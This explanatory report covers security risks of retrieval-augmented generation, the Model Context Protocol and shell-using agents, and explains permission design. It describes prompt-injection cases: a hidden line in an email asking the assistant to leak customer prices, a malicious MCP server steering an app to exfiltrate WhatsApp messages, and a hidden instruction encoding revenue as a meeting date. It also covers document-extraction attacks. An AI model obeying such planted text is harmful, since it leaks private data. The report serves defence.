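# Security risks of connecting language models to documents, tools and the command line

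## How a language model is connected to documents, tools and a command line

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a piece at a time. By itself, it can draw only on patterns from its training data and the text in its input. It cannot look up last week's orders, send a message or run another program. Organisations that want it to do such things connect it to other systems, mostly in three ways. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and call outside software. Many developers also let a model use a shell, a program for operating a computer by typing commands.

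Each connection adds a route through which private data can leak and attackers can get in. Someone who can write to a document or tool that the model reads may be able to steer the model. A model with access to mail, source code or customer records can do real damage, either because an attacker steers it or by mistake.

In an invented example, the staff of a company that builds industrial pumps use an assistant based on a commercial language model. The company has split its handbook, contracts, price lists and support tickets into 10,000 passages, which the assistant can search. The assistant also connects to three MCP servers, one each for mail, the company's code repository and the customer database. One developer runs the assistant on her own machine with access to a shell.

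### Documents: retrieval-augmented generation

A sales clerk asks the assistant what the company owes a customer whose delivery arrives more than ten days late. The answer is in a contract template that the model has never seen.

Long before the user asked the question, a program split every document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few paragraphs that the system stores and retrieves as units. A second, smaller model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The 10,000 embeddings, each with its chunk, make up the index.

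When the clerk's question arrives, the same small model turns it into an embedding too, and the system looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's list *q* and the chunk's list *c*:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is nearly the maximum of 1. A chunk at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and the system treats it as unrelated. (All three lists have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.) The system ranks the chunks by score and copies the *k* best into the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. With *k* = 5, it copies five chunks out of 10,000. The model then writes its answer from the question and those five chunks.

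That score doesn't depend on who wrote a chunk, whether it is true, or whether the clerk should be reading it, though a system can check these things separately. If a supplier's PDF lands in an indexed folder, the supplier's text can reach the model whenever it ranks among the top five results for a question someone asks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as central the fact that an attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt. The survey follows the path from source documents through indexing, retrieval and context assembly to the finished answer, and sorts 135 studies by the point at which an attack or a defence acts. Of the 64 studies that mainly concern attacks, 42 are about planting harmful content before retrieval and 16 are about trying to infer or extract private content. These counts show what researchers have studied,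 and real attackers may spread their effort quite differently.

### Tools: the Model Context Protocol

RAG, in this simple form, only supplies text. To act on other systems, the assistant needs tools, and MCP is now the usual way to provide them. David Soria Parra, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released the protocol that November. The company explained in its announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, that every new data source had until then needed its own custom connector. With a shared standard, a developer can write one server for a database and any compatible AI application can use it. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects.

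The Model Context Protocol has three kinds of participants, according to its official documentation (2026). The host is the AI application, here the company's assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the same machine as the host or on somebody else's. Each client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so the company's host runs three clients.

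The clerk now asks which customers are owed late-delivery compensation this month. The request goes through MCP as follows.

1. The host needs to know what the servers offer. Through its clients it sends each one a tools/list request, or reuses a recent answer. The database server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out which arguments the tool accepts.
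2. The host combines the lists from all three servers into one registry and places the descriptions in the context, next to the clerk's question. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions gradually.
3. The model selects a tool on the strength of those descriptions. It writes a structured request that names the database tool and fills in the arguments, in this case a query for orders that arrived more than ten days late.
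4. The host intercepts that request and sends it to the database server as a tools/call message. The server runs the query.
5. The result travels back to the host, which adds it to the context. The model writes an answer, or it calls another tool, perhaps the one that sends mail.

The model, rather than the clerk, chose which tools to use. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but this is not a requirement, because the protocol does not prescribe how to involve the user.

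The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not see the whole conversation or the inside of other servers, and that the host controls whatever passes between them. But the results from all the servers enter the same model context. A mail server cannot query the customer database, but the model reads what both return and can copy a customer's prices from a database result into an outgoing message. Keeping the servers' data separate therefore depends on how well the host controls what the model does with the text.

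Since November 2026, servers have also been able to put text in front of Anthropic's Claude models by supplying "skills", according to the company's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). A skill is a set of instructions for carrying out a longer job with the server's tools, whereas a tool description mainly explains what a tool does. Claude loads a skill when a task calls for it, and the skill changes whenever the server's operator updates it.

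MCP has spread quickly. Its two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reported in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that its software development kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems fetch the same package again each time they build a program, but tool calls have also grown. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' tool calls had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which does not give the underlying number. Claude made more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Japanese technology outlet @IT's coverage of a talk by Soria Parra that September. Most of these numbers come from organisations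 with a stake in the protocol's success. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which has no such stake, also described MCP as the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), but warned that MCP was being adopted faster than its security model was developing.

### The command line

The developer asks the assistant to find out why the program that calculates late-delivery compensation fails its tests, and to fix it.

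Here the assistant works as an agent, a model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the software around it passes that text to the shell. The operating system executes the command with the rights of some account, in this case the developer's. The software then adds the shell's output, a few lines about a failed test, to the model's context. The model reads it and writes a command to open the faulty file, then one to change a line, then one to run the tests again. The loop stops when the tests pass, the model stops issuing commands or the developer interrupts it.

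A model using an MCP server can call only the tools that the server provides, while a model using a shell can do anything that the account is permitted to do. The account that can run the tests can also delete the developer's files, read the passwords and keys stored on her machine, install software from the internet and upload a folder to someone else's server. The operating system checks whether the account has permission to do these things, but not whether the developer wanted them done. Some products therefore ask for approval before a command runs, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and programs a process can reach.

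Shell output deserves as much attention as the commands that produce it. Files that other people wrote, a downloaded package's documentation and error messages from an outside service all enter the same context as the developer's request.

### One stream of text

Suppose the assistant is halfway through a request. Its context holds the company's standing instructions, the clerk's question, five chunks from the index, the tool descriptions of three servers and the result of a database query. At least four parties may have written parts of this context, and the model receives all of it as one sequence of text.

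Developers put labels around the user's words and around tool results, and they train models to give more weight to instructions from the company or the user than to anything that looks like an instruction inside a document. These measures help, but they produce a learned tendency, which can fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, described such measures as attempts to lay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" over a technology that does not inherently distinguish them.

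The NCSC's title compares these attacks to SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a careless program pastes it into its query, so the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, because the database never executes what arrives as data. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way. For this reason, the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks on models, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

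**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so that the attacker never talks to the model. The Record, a news site on computer security, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve the applicant for interview. At the pump company, a customer could send an email with a line in white letters below the signature, asking any AI assistant to look up what other customers pay and include the prices in its reply. The customer would not have to break into anything to try this. The clerk, who cannot see the line, asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The model may well ignore the hidden line, but experiments are needed to find out how often models do so.

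A **confused deputy** is a program with high privileges that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. The customer has no access to the database, but the assistant does. If the hidden line works, the database server receives a well-formed query with valid credentials from an authorized program, so it returns the prices. They leak even though every access control has worked properly. The NCSC recommends thinking about prompt injection this way and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The NSA describes a case in which users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, granted its tools blanket access to all their repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

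**Least privilege** is the practice of giving each user or program only the access that its task needs. To find late deliveries, the company's database server needs to read order numbers, customer names and dates, but it does not need to read prices or change anything. If the company gives it an account with just those rights, the hidden line may still fool the model, but the query for prices fails. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC's advice is broadly to assume that some injections will succeed, and to limit which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. Even with least privilege, an assistant that answers mail has to be able to read and send it, and those two rights are enough to leak a good deal of information.

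### Two directions of harm

A connection between a model and a tool can cause harm in either direction. In the direction from tool to model, the harm comes from text that steers the model. This text may be a tool's description, a skill or a result, and a poisoned chunk from the document index works the same way. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected one AI application to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server never contacted WhatsApp, but its tool descriptions alone led the application to fetch the user's messages through the trusted server and hand them over. To make detection harder, the researchers had the malicious server present a harmless description at installation and switch to the malicious one after its second use.

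When a model sends data to a tool, its arguments or the data it writes can harm the tool or whoever reads from the tool next. Suppose the company's repository server pastes a file name from the model straight into a shell command. If the "file name" contains a command of its own, that command will run on the server. The NSA reports this pattern in open-source MCP agents, where attackers could run arbitrary commands because the software executed tool parameters without checking them. Harm is less conspicuous when it is delayed, as when the model copies a sentence from a customer's email into the notes field of the database and another agent reads it a week later and treats it as an instruction. Harm can also occur without an attacker. If the clerk asks the assistant to tidy up duplicate orders and the model misjudges which ones are duplicates, a valid deletion request will remove the wrong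 orders.

The white-lettered email uses both directions in turn. The mail tool's result steers the model, and the model then sends a harmful query and a harmful reply. The two directions differ in where the defences sit and in how strict the specification is. Under the specification, servers must validate the inputs they receive and clean up the outputs they return, whereas clients only *should* check a result before passing it to the model and show the user a tool's inputs before the call. A malicious server will ignore its obligations, so protecting the model from its results depends on the client's check, which the specification only recommends.

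### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about these risks rest on very different kinds of evidence. An analysis of a design can show that an attack is possible because nothing in the rules prevents it, but not how often such attacks happen. A vulnerability report is more concrete, since it identifies a flaw in a particular version of a product, often with a demonstration, but it does not establish that anyone exploited the flaw. Such reports also usually become outdated quickly. For example, the NSA's list includes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a testing tool, that let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

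Controlled experiments measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach whatever outcome the researchers count as success. The definition of success matters because one team may count an attack when the model calls the wrong tool, while another may count it only when private data reaches the attacker. If 40 of 100 hidden lines fool a model in a laboratory, that does not mean 40 per cent of companies will lose data, or that next year's model will do as badly. Tests of safeguards have the same limits, and a real attacker can also study the safeguard and adapt.

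Scans of deployed servers measure prevalence, such as how many reachable servers lack a password. They miss servers on private networks and rarely reveal whether an exposed server holds anything worth stealing. Only incident reports document actual harm, but they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble or how many victims didn't report an incident. Sources do not always separate these categories. The NSA presents its examples as risks that people have "identified and/or exploited in the real world", and the WhatsApp case counts as "identified" because it was a demonstration by researchers.

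## Analysis of the design: whose permissions the assistant uses

When a clerk opens a file on the pump company's server, the server checks the file's access-control list, which records who may read or change the file, and refuses access if she is not listed. When she asks the assistant about the same file, the assistant's software reads it for her. The software may use her permissions, its own, or those of whichever account the installer used. The system's designer makes this choice, often without noticing, and anyone with the plans can work out much of what follows from it before any attack.

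A company can make the choice deliberately by using permission tiers. A tier is a level of access, set by how sensitive the data is or by how harmful and reversible an action is. The pump company might put its handbook in a tier for all staff, its price lists in one for sales and its salary reviews in one for directors. The file server already enforces similar limits, but the assistant works from its own copy of the documents, so it has to enforce them too.

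### How an index loses track of who may read what

The indexing program has to read every document that anyone might ask about, so companies tend to run it under a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with permission to read everything. The program puts the chunks and their embeddings in the index, but the access-control lists stay on the file server. Unless the program also copies each document's list to every chunk, the index has no record of who may read it. A clerk who asks about pay for late shifts may then get the directors' salary review, because its embedding is the closest to the question's.

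Instructing the model not to reveal salaries is a poor substitute for the missing lists. The salaries are already in the context by then, and the model will probably, but not certainly, follow the instruction. A dependable check has to run in ordinary software before the model reads anything.

Once every chunk carries its list, the system can search only among the chunks that the user may read, or it can search all of them and strike out the forbidden ones afterwards. Either way the model never sees a forbidden chunk, but the user can get very different answers. Suppose the clerk may read 10 per cent of the company's 10,000 chunks, and her clearance for a chunk has nothing to do with its relevance to her question. If the system filters first, it ranks her 1,000 chunks and returns the best ten. If it searches first, it finds the best ten of all 10,000, and each has a one in ten chance of surviving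 the filter:

expected number left = 10 × 0.1 = 1

chance that none is left = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About one search in three returns nothing, even though the clerk is allowed to read 1,000 chunks and some of them might have answered her question. The system can compensate by fetching more candidates. Fetching 50 would leave an average of five that she is allowed to read, but the system needs to fetch about 90 to be 95 per cent sure of leaving at least five. For a user who is allowed to read only 1 per cent of the chunks, it needs to fetch roughly 900.

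In practice, clearance and relevance are related. A sales clerk mostly asks about sales and may read most of the sales documents, so filtering after the search removes fewer of her results than these numbers indicate. It removes more when she asks about planned redundancies, because the closest chunks are all in the directors' folder. If the system then reports that it has hidden ten results, she can infer that restricted documents on the subject exist.

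In a large index, filtering first with a strict filter slows the search or makes it miss good chunks. To avoid comparing a question with every chunk, the search follows precomputed links from one embedding to its neighbours, and the filter removes many of the embeddings along the way. But filtering first also keeps forbidden text out of the intermediate stages, such as a second model that re-ranks the candidates, or the logs.

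A company can also build a separate index for each tier. The clerk's questions then go only to the staff and sales indexes, so the salary review cannot appear in the results even if a programmer forgets a filter, because it is in a different index. This suits a company with a few broad tiers. A company with three levels of sensitivity in each of eight departments would have to maintain 24 indexes, and a document shared with four named people would fit none of them. Such a company might reserve separate indexes for its most sensitive material and filter the rest.

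### Stale permissions, cached answers and wrong labels

A copied access-control list goes out of date when the original changes. If the clerk moves from sales to the warehouse on Monday morning and the index updates its lists every night, she can query the price lists through the assistant all day after she has lost access to them on the file server. The system could close this gap by checking permissions on the file server for each candidate chunk during the search, but this would slow every query. The permissions on summaries are easier to overlook. If the assistant saves a summary of a directors' meeting as a new document, it gets the folder's list, which may include people who cannot read the minutes.

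Caches raise the same problem. To save money, a system may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks a similar question. If a director asks about the profit margin on a pump and the clerk asks the same an hour later, the system gives her the stored answer without running a search, so it never applies the permission filter. The cache has to record whose permissions produced each answer and reuse it only for people with at least the same access.

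*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea of the confused deputy to document retrieval, with an early demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It showed that secret data could be leaked by exploiting the way Copilot cached material during retrieval, and that text planted in a company document could corrupt Copilot's answers to other employees. Microsoft has changed the product many times since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

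Many companies add sensitivity labels on top of access-control lists. A user or program labels a file "Confidential", and a data loss prevention policy, which sets what software may do with labelled material, stops the assistant from processing it. In early 2026 this second check failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was drawing on confidential emails despite the policy. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. No attacker was involved. The site pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to include when testing such a policy.

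According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft maintained that nobody had received a summary of a message they could not already open. This is plausible, since people's sent mail and drafts are normally their own. The label failed while the access-control lists still worked, which is much less serious than employees reading mail they have no permission to open. But the companies had bought the label to keep certain text away from the AI system even when the user may read it, which the lists do not do. Once such text is in the context, the assistant can include it in the next thing the user asks it to write, which may be for somebody else.

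Labels also have gaps when the software works as designed. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) cites Microsoft documentation that says a label excludes content from Copilot in some Office applications but not in Teams or Copilot Chat. Automatic labelling covered only Office files and PDFs in March 2025, according to *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), so the policy could not apply to the video recording of a confidential meeting. In the same article, the site praised the policy because users saw no trace of a blocked document. When the site tested the repaired policy on an email in 2026, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content, which revealed that the email existed.

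### Answers that more than one person will read

So far the system has checked the permissions of one person, the user who asks. But the clerk often asks the assistant to write something for someone else. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that the check has to cover everyone who takes part. All of them work at Microsoft. If *A*(*d*) is the set of people on document *d*'s access-control list, and *P* is the set of people who take part in an exchange, including those who will receive the result, their rule is:

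*d* may enter the context only if *P* ⊆ *A*(*d*)

Every participant must be allowed to read the document. The main example shows what goes wrong without this requirement. Bob, who can only send Alice emails, writes to suggest a meeting. His message contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox with her permissions, finds that the revenue is 7 million dollars and suggests 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends the reply.

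Every access check that considers only Alice passes, because she may read the figure. Her review of the draft doesn't stop the leak, and a filter that scans outgoing text for revenue figures finds none. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the leak would also get past CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request before the model reads any untrusted text. Under their rule, the attack fails at the search. Bob is not on the document's list, so the system either leaves the figure out or asks Alice for explicit consent to use it. The system doesn't need to recognise Bob's instruction as malicious, which is useful because his message could be identical to one Alice's manager might legitimately write. In their second scenario, Bob hides an instruction in a shared document and later reads what Alice's assistant has added from files that only she can open.

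They call this a demonstration, and it is a convincing analysis of a design, but they do not measure how often the attack works on any product or how much less useful the rule makes the assistant, which could be a lot. If four participants may each read half of the documents and their clearances are unrelated, only about 6 per cent of the documents (0.5⁴) are open to all four. Colleagues' clearances usually overlap much more than this, but a customer is on none of the pump company's lists. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop the assistant from using the contract template to tell a customer what the company owes for a late delivery. Telling customers this is the clerk's job, and she would have to consent to each such use of the template. "Use the revenue of Project X in a reply to Bob?" is a far better question than "Is this draft all right?", but people who answer dozens of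 such questions a day may stop reading them.

The rule also depends on correct lists and a complete set of participants. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists change and can be wrong, and cite a 2024 report that customers had found Copilot could let them read personnel documents and the chief executive's emails. If a folder is open to the whole company by mistake, the rule lets everyone's assistant use it. A recipient who forwards the reply adds a reader whose permissions nobody checked. Because the rule concerns confidentiality, it does not block a poisoned chunk that everybody is allowed to read.

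Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts such as the company's own documents, requires a stricter approach. Afterwards there are no chunks to filter, because what the model has learned is spread across its internal numbers, and it may repeat or paraphrase any of it to anyone. Bhatt and colleagues consider several remedies and conclude that none guarantees secrecy. Differential privacy, for instance, adds randomness during training to limit the influence of any single record, but a company's secret may appear in hundreds of related records, and hiding all of them would ruin the model. They therefore decide access before training. If a company trains a model on a set of documents *D*, a person *u* may use it only if *u* ∈ *A*(*d*) for every *d* in *D*.

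If the company trained a model on every document, hardly anyone would be allowed to use it. It has to choose a set of documents and a set of people who may all read every one of them, which mathematicians call a biclique. Say the pump company has 100 employees and 1,000 documents, of which 700 are open to everyone and 200 more only to the 20 people in sales. A model for all staff covers 700 × 100 = 70,000 permitted document-reader pairs, and a model for sales covers 900 × 20 = 18,000. Bhatt and colleagues' method picks the largest product, so it would choose the general model, even though the sales staff might gain most from one trained on the price lists. An administrator can override this by naming the group or by setting a minimum number of documents. With a minimum of 800, the method would choose the sales model.

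No known method finds the best biclique quickly in every case, so the proposed method uses an approximation. It starts from each distinct access-control list, collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, and then adds anyone else who may read them all. This works well where a few lists govern most documents. Microsoft has built the method into Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data. When no suitable fine-tuned model exists for a group of participants, for example because one of them is an outsider, the system should fall back on a general model. Since Microsoft sells the product, an independent measurement of how much the restrictions reduce its usefulness would be valuable.

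### Tiers for actions

Besides reading, the assistant acts through tools, and the company can sort these actions by what happens if a tool call is wrong.

| Tier | Example at the pump company | If the call is wrong | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an order | Private data enters the context and may leak later | The user's permission for that record |
| Reversible write | Add a note to a customer's file | Someone has to notice and undo it | Permission, a log and a way to restore the old version |
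| Irreversible or external | Send an email, pay an invoice, delete a backup | Nobody can take it back | A person's approval before the call |

In practice, some actions are hard to assign to a single tier. Fetching a web page belongs in the external tier, even though it seems only to read data, because the address the model requests can contain a customer's prices, which the site's owner then receives. A change to a bank account number is reversible only until the next payment goes out.

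In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommended a similar classification. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the agencies wrote jointly, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where errors would do serious damage, such as for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, text that gets a model to make a payment could also get it to treat the payment as routine.

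### The user's rights and the agent's own

When the assistant calls the customer database, it can present the clerk's credential or its own. If it presents the clerk's, the database applies her rights, and the assistant can do no more than she could. If it presents its own, the database applies the assistant's rights, which are usually broad enough to serve everybody. The second arrangement makes a confused deputy possible. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent that has broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

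If the agent had acted with that employee's rights, the deletion would have failed. But acting with the user's rights protects little when the user has many. The developer's command-line agent, for example, already has all of her rights. Some agents also run at night, when no user is present whose rights they could use.

A safer design permits only what all the relevant parties permit:

allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights the task needs

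Suppose the clerk may read orders and prices and edit customer records, and the assistant may read orders and prices and send mail. Both may read orders and prices, but the search for late deliveries needs only orders, so the assistant may read only those. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the task needs. If the model decides, the hidden line in a customer's email can influence the decision.

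The agencies also want every agent to have its own identity, with its own keys and an entry in a registry. The assistant can still use the clerk's rights, and the log can record that the assistant made a query on her behalf. If the assistant uses her login, nobody can later tell its actions from hers.

### Checks at start-up and checks at each call

In the most detailed scenario in the agencies' guidance, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions trigger no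 alerts and look normal in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out.

The agencies invented this case to illustrate a risk, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show how several reasonable shortcuts combine. Checking permissions at every call would not have helped much on its own, because the agent had permission to approve payments and each check would have passed. To prevent the loss, the organisation would have had to give the agent less access or require a person to approve payments above some amount.

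Repeated checks also stop an agent from relying on outdated permissions. The agencies give the example of an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access when the system starts, and the agent then relies on stored permission decisions. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because the system never reviews those decisions. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an agent keeps a withdrawn right until somebody restarts it, whereas with a check at each call it loses the right at its next action. Credentials that expire after ten minutes are almost as effective, since a withdrawn right then lasts ten minutes at most.

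Checking every call takes time, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one job. *Beyond Zero* (2026), which describes a security architecture for companies, explains that checks must be fast, so the system has to work out most of the relevant facts in advance. These include a person's role, the human who controls an agent and what a document is about. AI produces some of this information. A check at the moment of access may therefore rely on a job title or document description that is out of date, so the company also has to limit how old these facts can be.

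Rights also add up when one agent has several tools. Reading mail, looking up prices and sending mail are each fairly harmless, so a company that reviews each tool separately may approve all three. Together they give the agent everything it needs to follow the hidden line in a customer's email. With three tools, data can pass from one tool to another in six ways, since each can feed either of the other two. With ten tools there are ninety such paths, and reviewing the tools one at a time covers none of them.

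The agencies recommend dividing the work among agents with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the pump company, one agent could read incoming mail and pass on only an order number and a category of complaint, while a second agent, which has no access to the email, looks up the order. The hidden line then has very little chance of reaching the second agent. The drawback is that the second agent has only the information the first passed on, and a person has to handle awkward requests. More generally, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out much of what the pump company's assistant does, and probably much of what companies already use agents for.

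### Authorization in five versions of MCP

MCP could have settled some of these questions for everyone who uses it, but its first version, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. Developers had to devise their own arrangements, such as a fixed key in a configuration file, which identifies a program but not the person using it.

The second version of the Model Context Protocol, of 26 March 2025, added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to the protocol's changelog. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you allow an application to use your calendar. The user logs in at an authorization server and agrees to the access. That server gives the client a token to present with each request, and the token's scopes define which actions it permits. The client never receives the user's password, and the MCP server can distinguish the clerk's requests from a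 director's. The same version let servers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help a host assign the tool to a tier. But each server writes its own marks, so a malicious server can mark a destructive tool as read-only.

Under the March version, an MCP server might have to run a login system as well as its tools. The version of 18 June 2025 moved logins and the issuing of tokens to a dedicated authorization server, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog also lists a new requirement, Resource Indicators, meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. If the clerk's client sent its token for the mail server to a malicious weather server, the weather server could use it to read her mail. With a Resource Indicator, the client states which server it wants a token for, and the authorization server issues one for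 that server only. The protection works as long as the mail server rejects tokens issued for other servers.

The 25 November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol let clients request scopes in steps, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The assistant can start with permission to read orders and request permission to change them when a task requires it, so it doesn't hold broad rights from the start. This version also introduced Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client identify itself by the web address where its description is published. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a program could register itself with an authorization server and supply its own details.

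The fifth version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) took effect on 28 July 2026, and its *Key Changes* (2026) lists a defence against mix-up attacks. An assistant connected to many servers may deal with many authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. After a user logs in, an honest authorization server returns a short code that the client exchanges for a token. In a mix-up attack, the attacker misleads the client about which server issued the code, so the client sends it to the wrong party. Before using the code, clients must now check that the issuer's name in the response matches the one they recorded. According to the project's announcement of the release candidate, this class of attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. The defence is incomplete because authorization servers *should* include the name but don't have to, and clients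 must check it only when it is present. The project expects a future version to reject responses without the name.

Clients must also store credentials separately for each issuer and never present one issuer's credentials to another. Dynamic Client Registration is now deprecated, though it will keep working for at least a year. Servers must mark lists of tools and certain other results as "public" or "private", which controls whether a shared cache may store them. This addresses the problem of the director's cached answer if the server chooses the right mark.

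Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that these refinements apply long-established OAuth practice to MCP rather than introduce new ideas. This is a fair description, and somewhat reassuring because those practices have been tested for years. However, one of the clarifications works against least privilege. When a client asks for an additional scope, it should keep the scopes it requested before. This prevents a long job from losing a right halfway through, but it also means that an agent's rights can grow with every step.

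The fifth version also removed sessions, which the protocol had used to link one request to the next. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, now gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. The identifier stays in the model's context, and the model can pass it to another tool. A careful server will therefore check that the person presenting the identifier owns the order, rather than treat the identifier as proof of ownership. The designers also removed a function that listed running tasks, because without sessions they could not safely limit the list to the right user's tasks.

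The people who build and run the systems still make most of the decisions in this section. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol's current specification. The project's guidance "strongly" recommends it for servers that handle personal data or need to record who did what, and scans of deployed servers can show how many operators have followed that advice. The protocol also does not determine how finely a server divides its scopes. If the mail server offers a single scope for all mail functions, an assistant that needs to read mail can also send it. A valid token shows that the clerk authorized the client, but not that she wanted a particular call, so a request prompted by the hidden line in a customer's email passes every check that the specification's five versions have added.

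Some servers act as proxies, passing requests on to another company's service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy problem in these proxies as its first attack. A proxy may appear to the outside service as a single client, whoever is using it. If the clerk once gave consent through the company's assistant, the service may then treat that consent as covering an attacker's client too, unless the proxy asks her separately for each client.

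The specification advises against using the authorization framework for servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the host. These servers take their credentials from the environment, which is the settings and keys available to programs on the user's account. A local server can therefore start work with whatever keys the user has left there, without a consent screen appearing.

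## Experiments on extracting private documents through retrieval

Suppose the pump company has set all its permissions correctly and now offers its distributors a second assistant, which answers technical questions using 10,000 passages from repair reports. The assistant may use any report to give a distributor a good answer about why a seal keeps failing. But the company doesn't want distributors to obtain the reports themselves, which name customers and took twenty years to collect. An access-control list cannot express this rule, because it only grants or denies access to each document, and every distributor may benefit from every document.

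Researchers have studied four attacks on such a collection.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A document, and access to the assistant | Knowledge of whether the document is in the store | Share of documents classified correctly |
| Verbatim extraction | Access to the assistant | Retrieved passages, word for word | Number of different passages that appear in the answers |
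| Implicit extraction | Access to the assistant and, usually, its subject | The content of the passages in other words | Share of passages covered, or the quality of a copy built from the answers |
| Embedding inversion | Stolen embeddings, and access to the model that made them | The text behind the embeddings | Share of texts recovered exactly |

### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference can reveal private information even though the attacker already has the document. If a hospital's store contains only the records of patients with one disease, finding a person's record there reveals the diagnosis. A competitor with a copy of a confidential tender could find out whether the pump company has also obtained it.

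One method blanks out words in the document and asks the assistant to fill them in, which is much easier if retrieval has given the model the full text. Another compares the assistant's answer with the document and treats a close resemblance as a sign that the document is in the collection. Both can produce false positives, because a model can complete a predictable text that it has never retrieved. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that runs the same test on a reference system and adjusts for how easy the document was to guess. According to Xu and colleagues, a third method asks questions that the assistant can answer only if it has the document, and these are hard to tell from ordinary questions.

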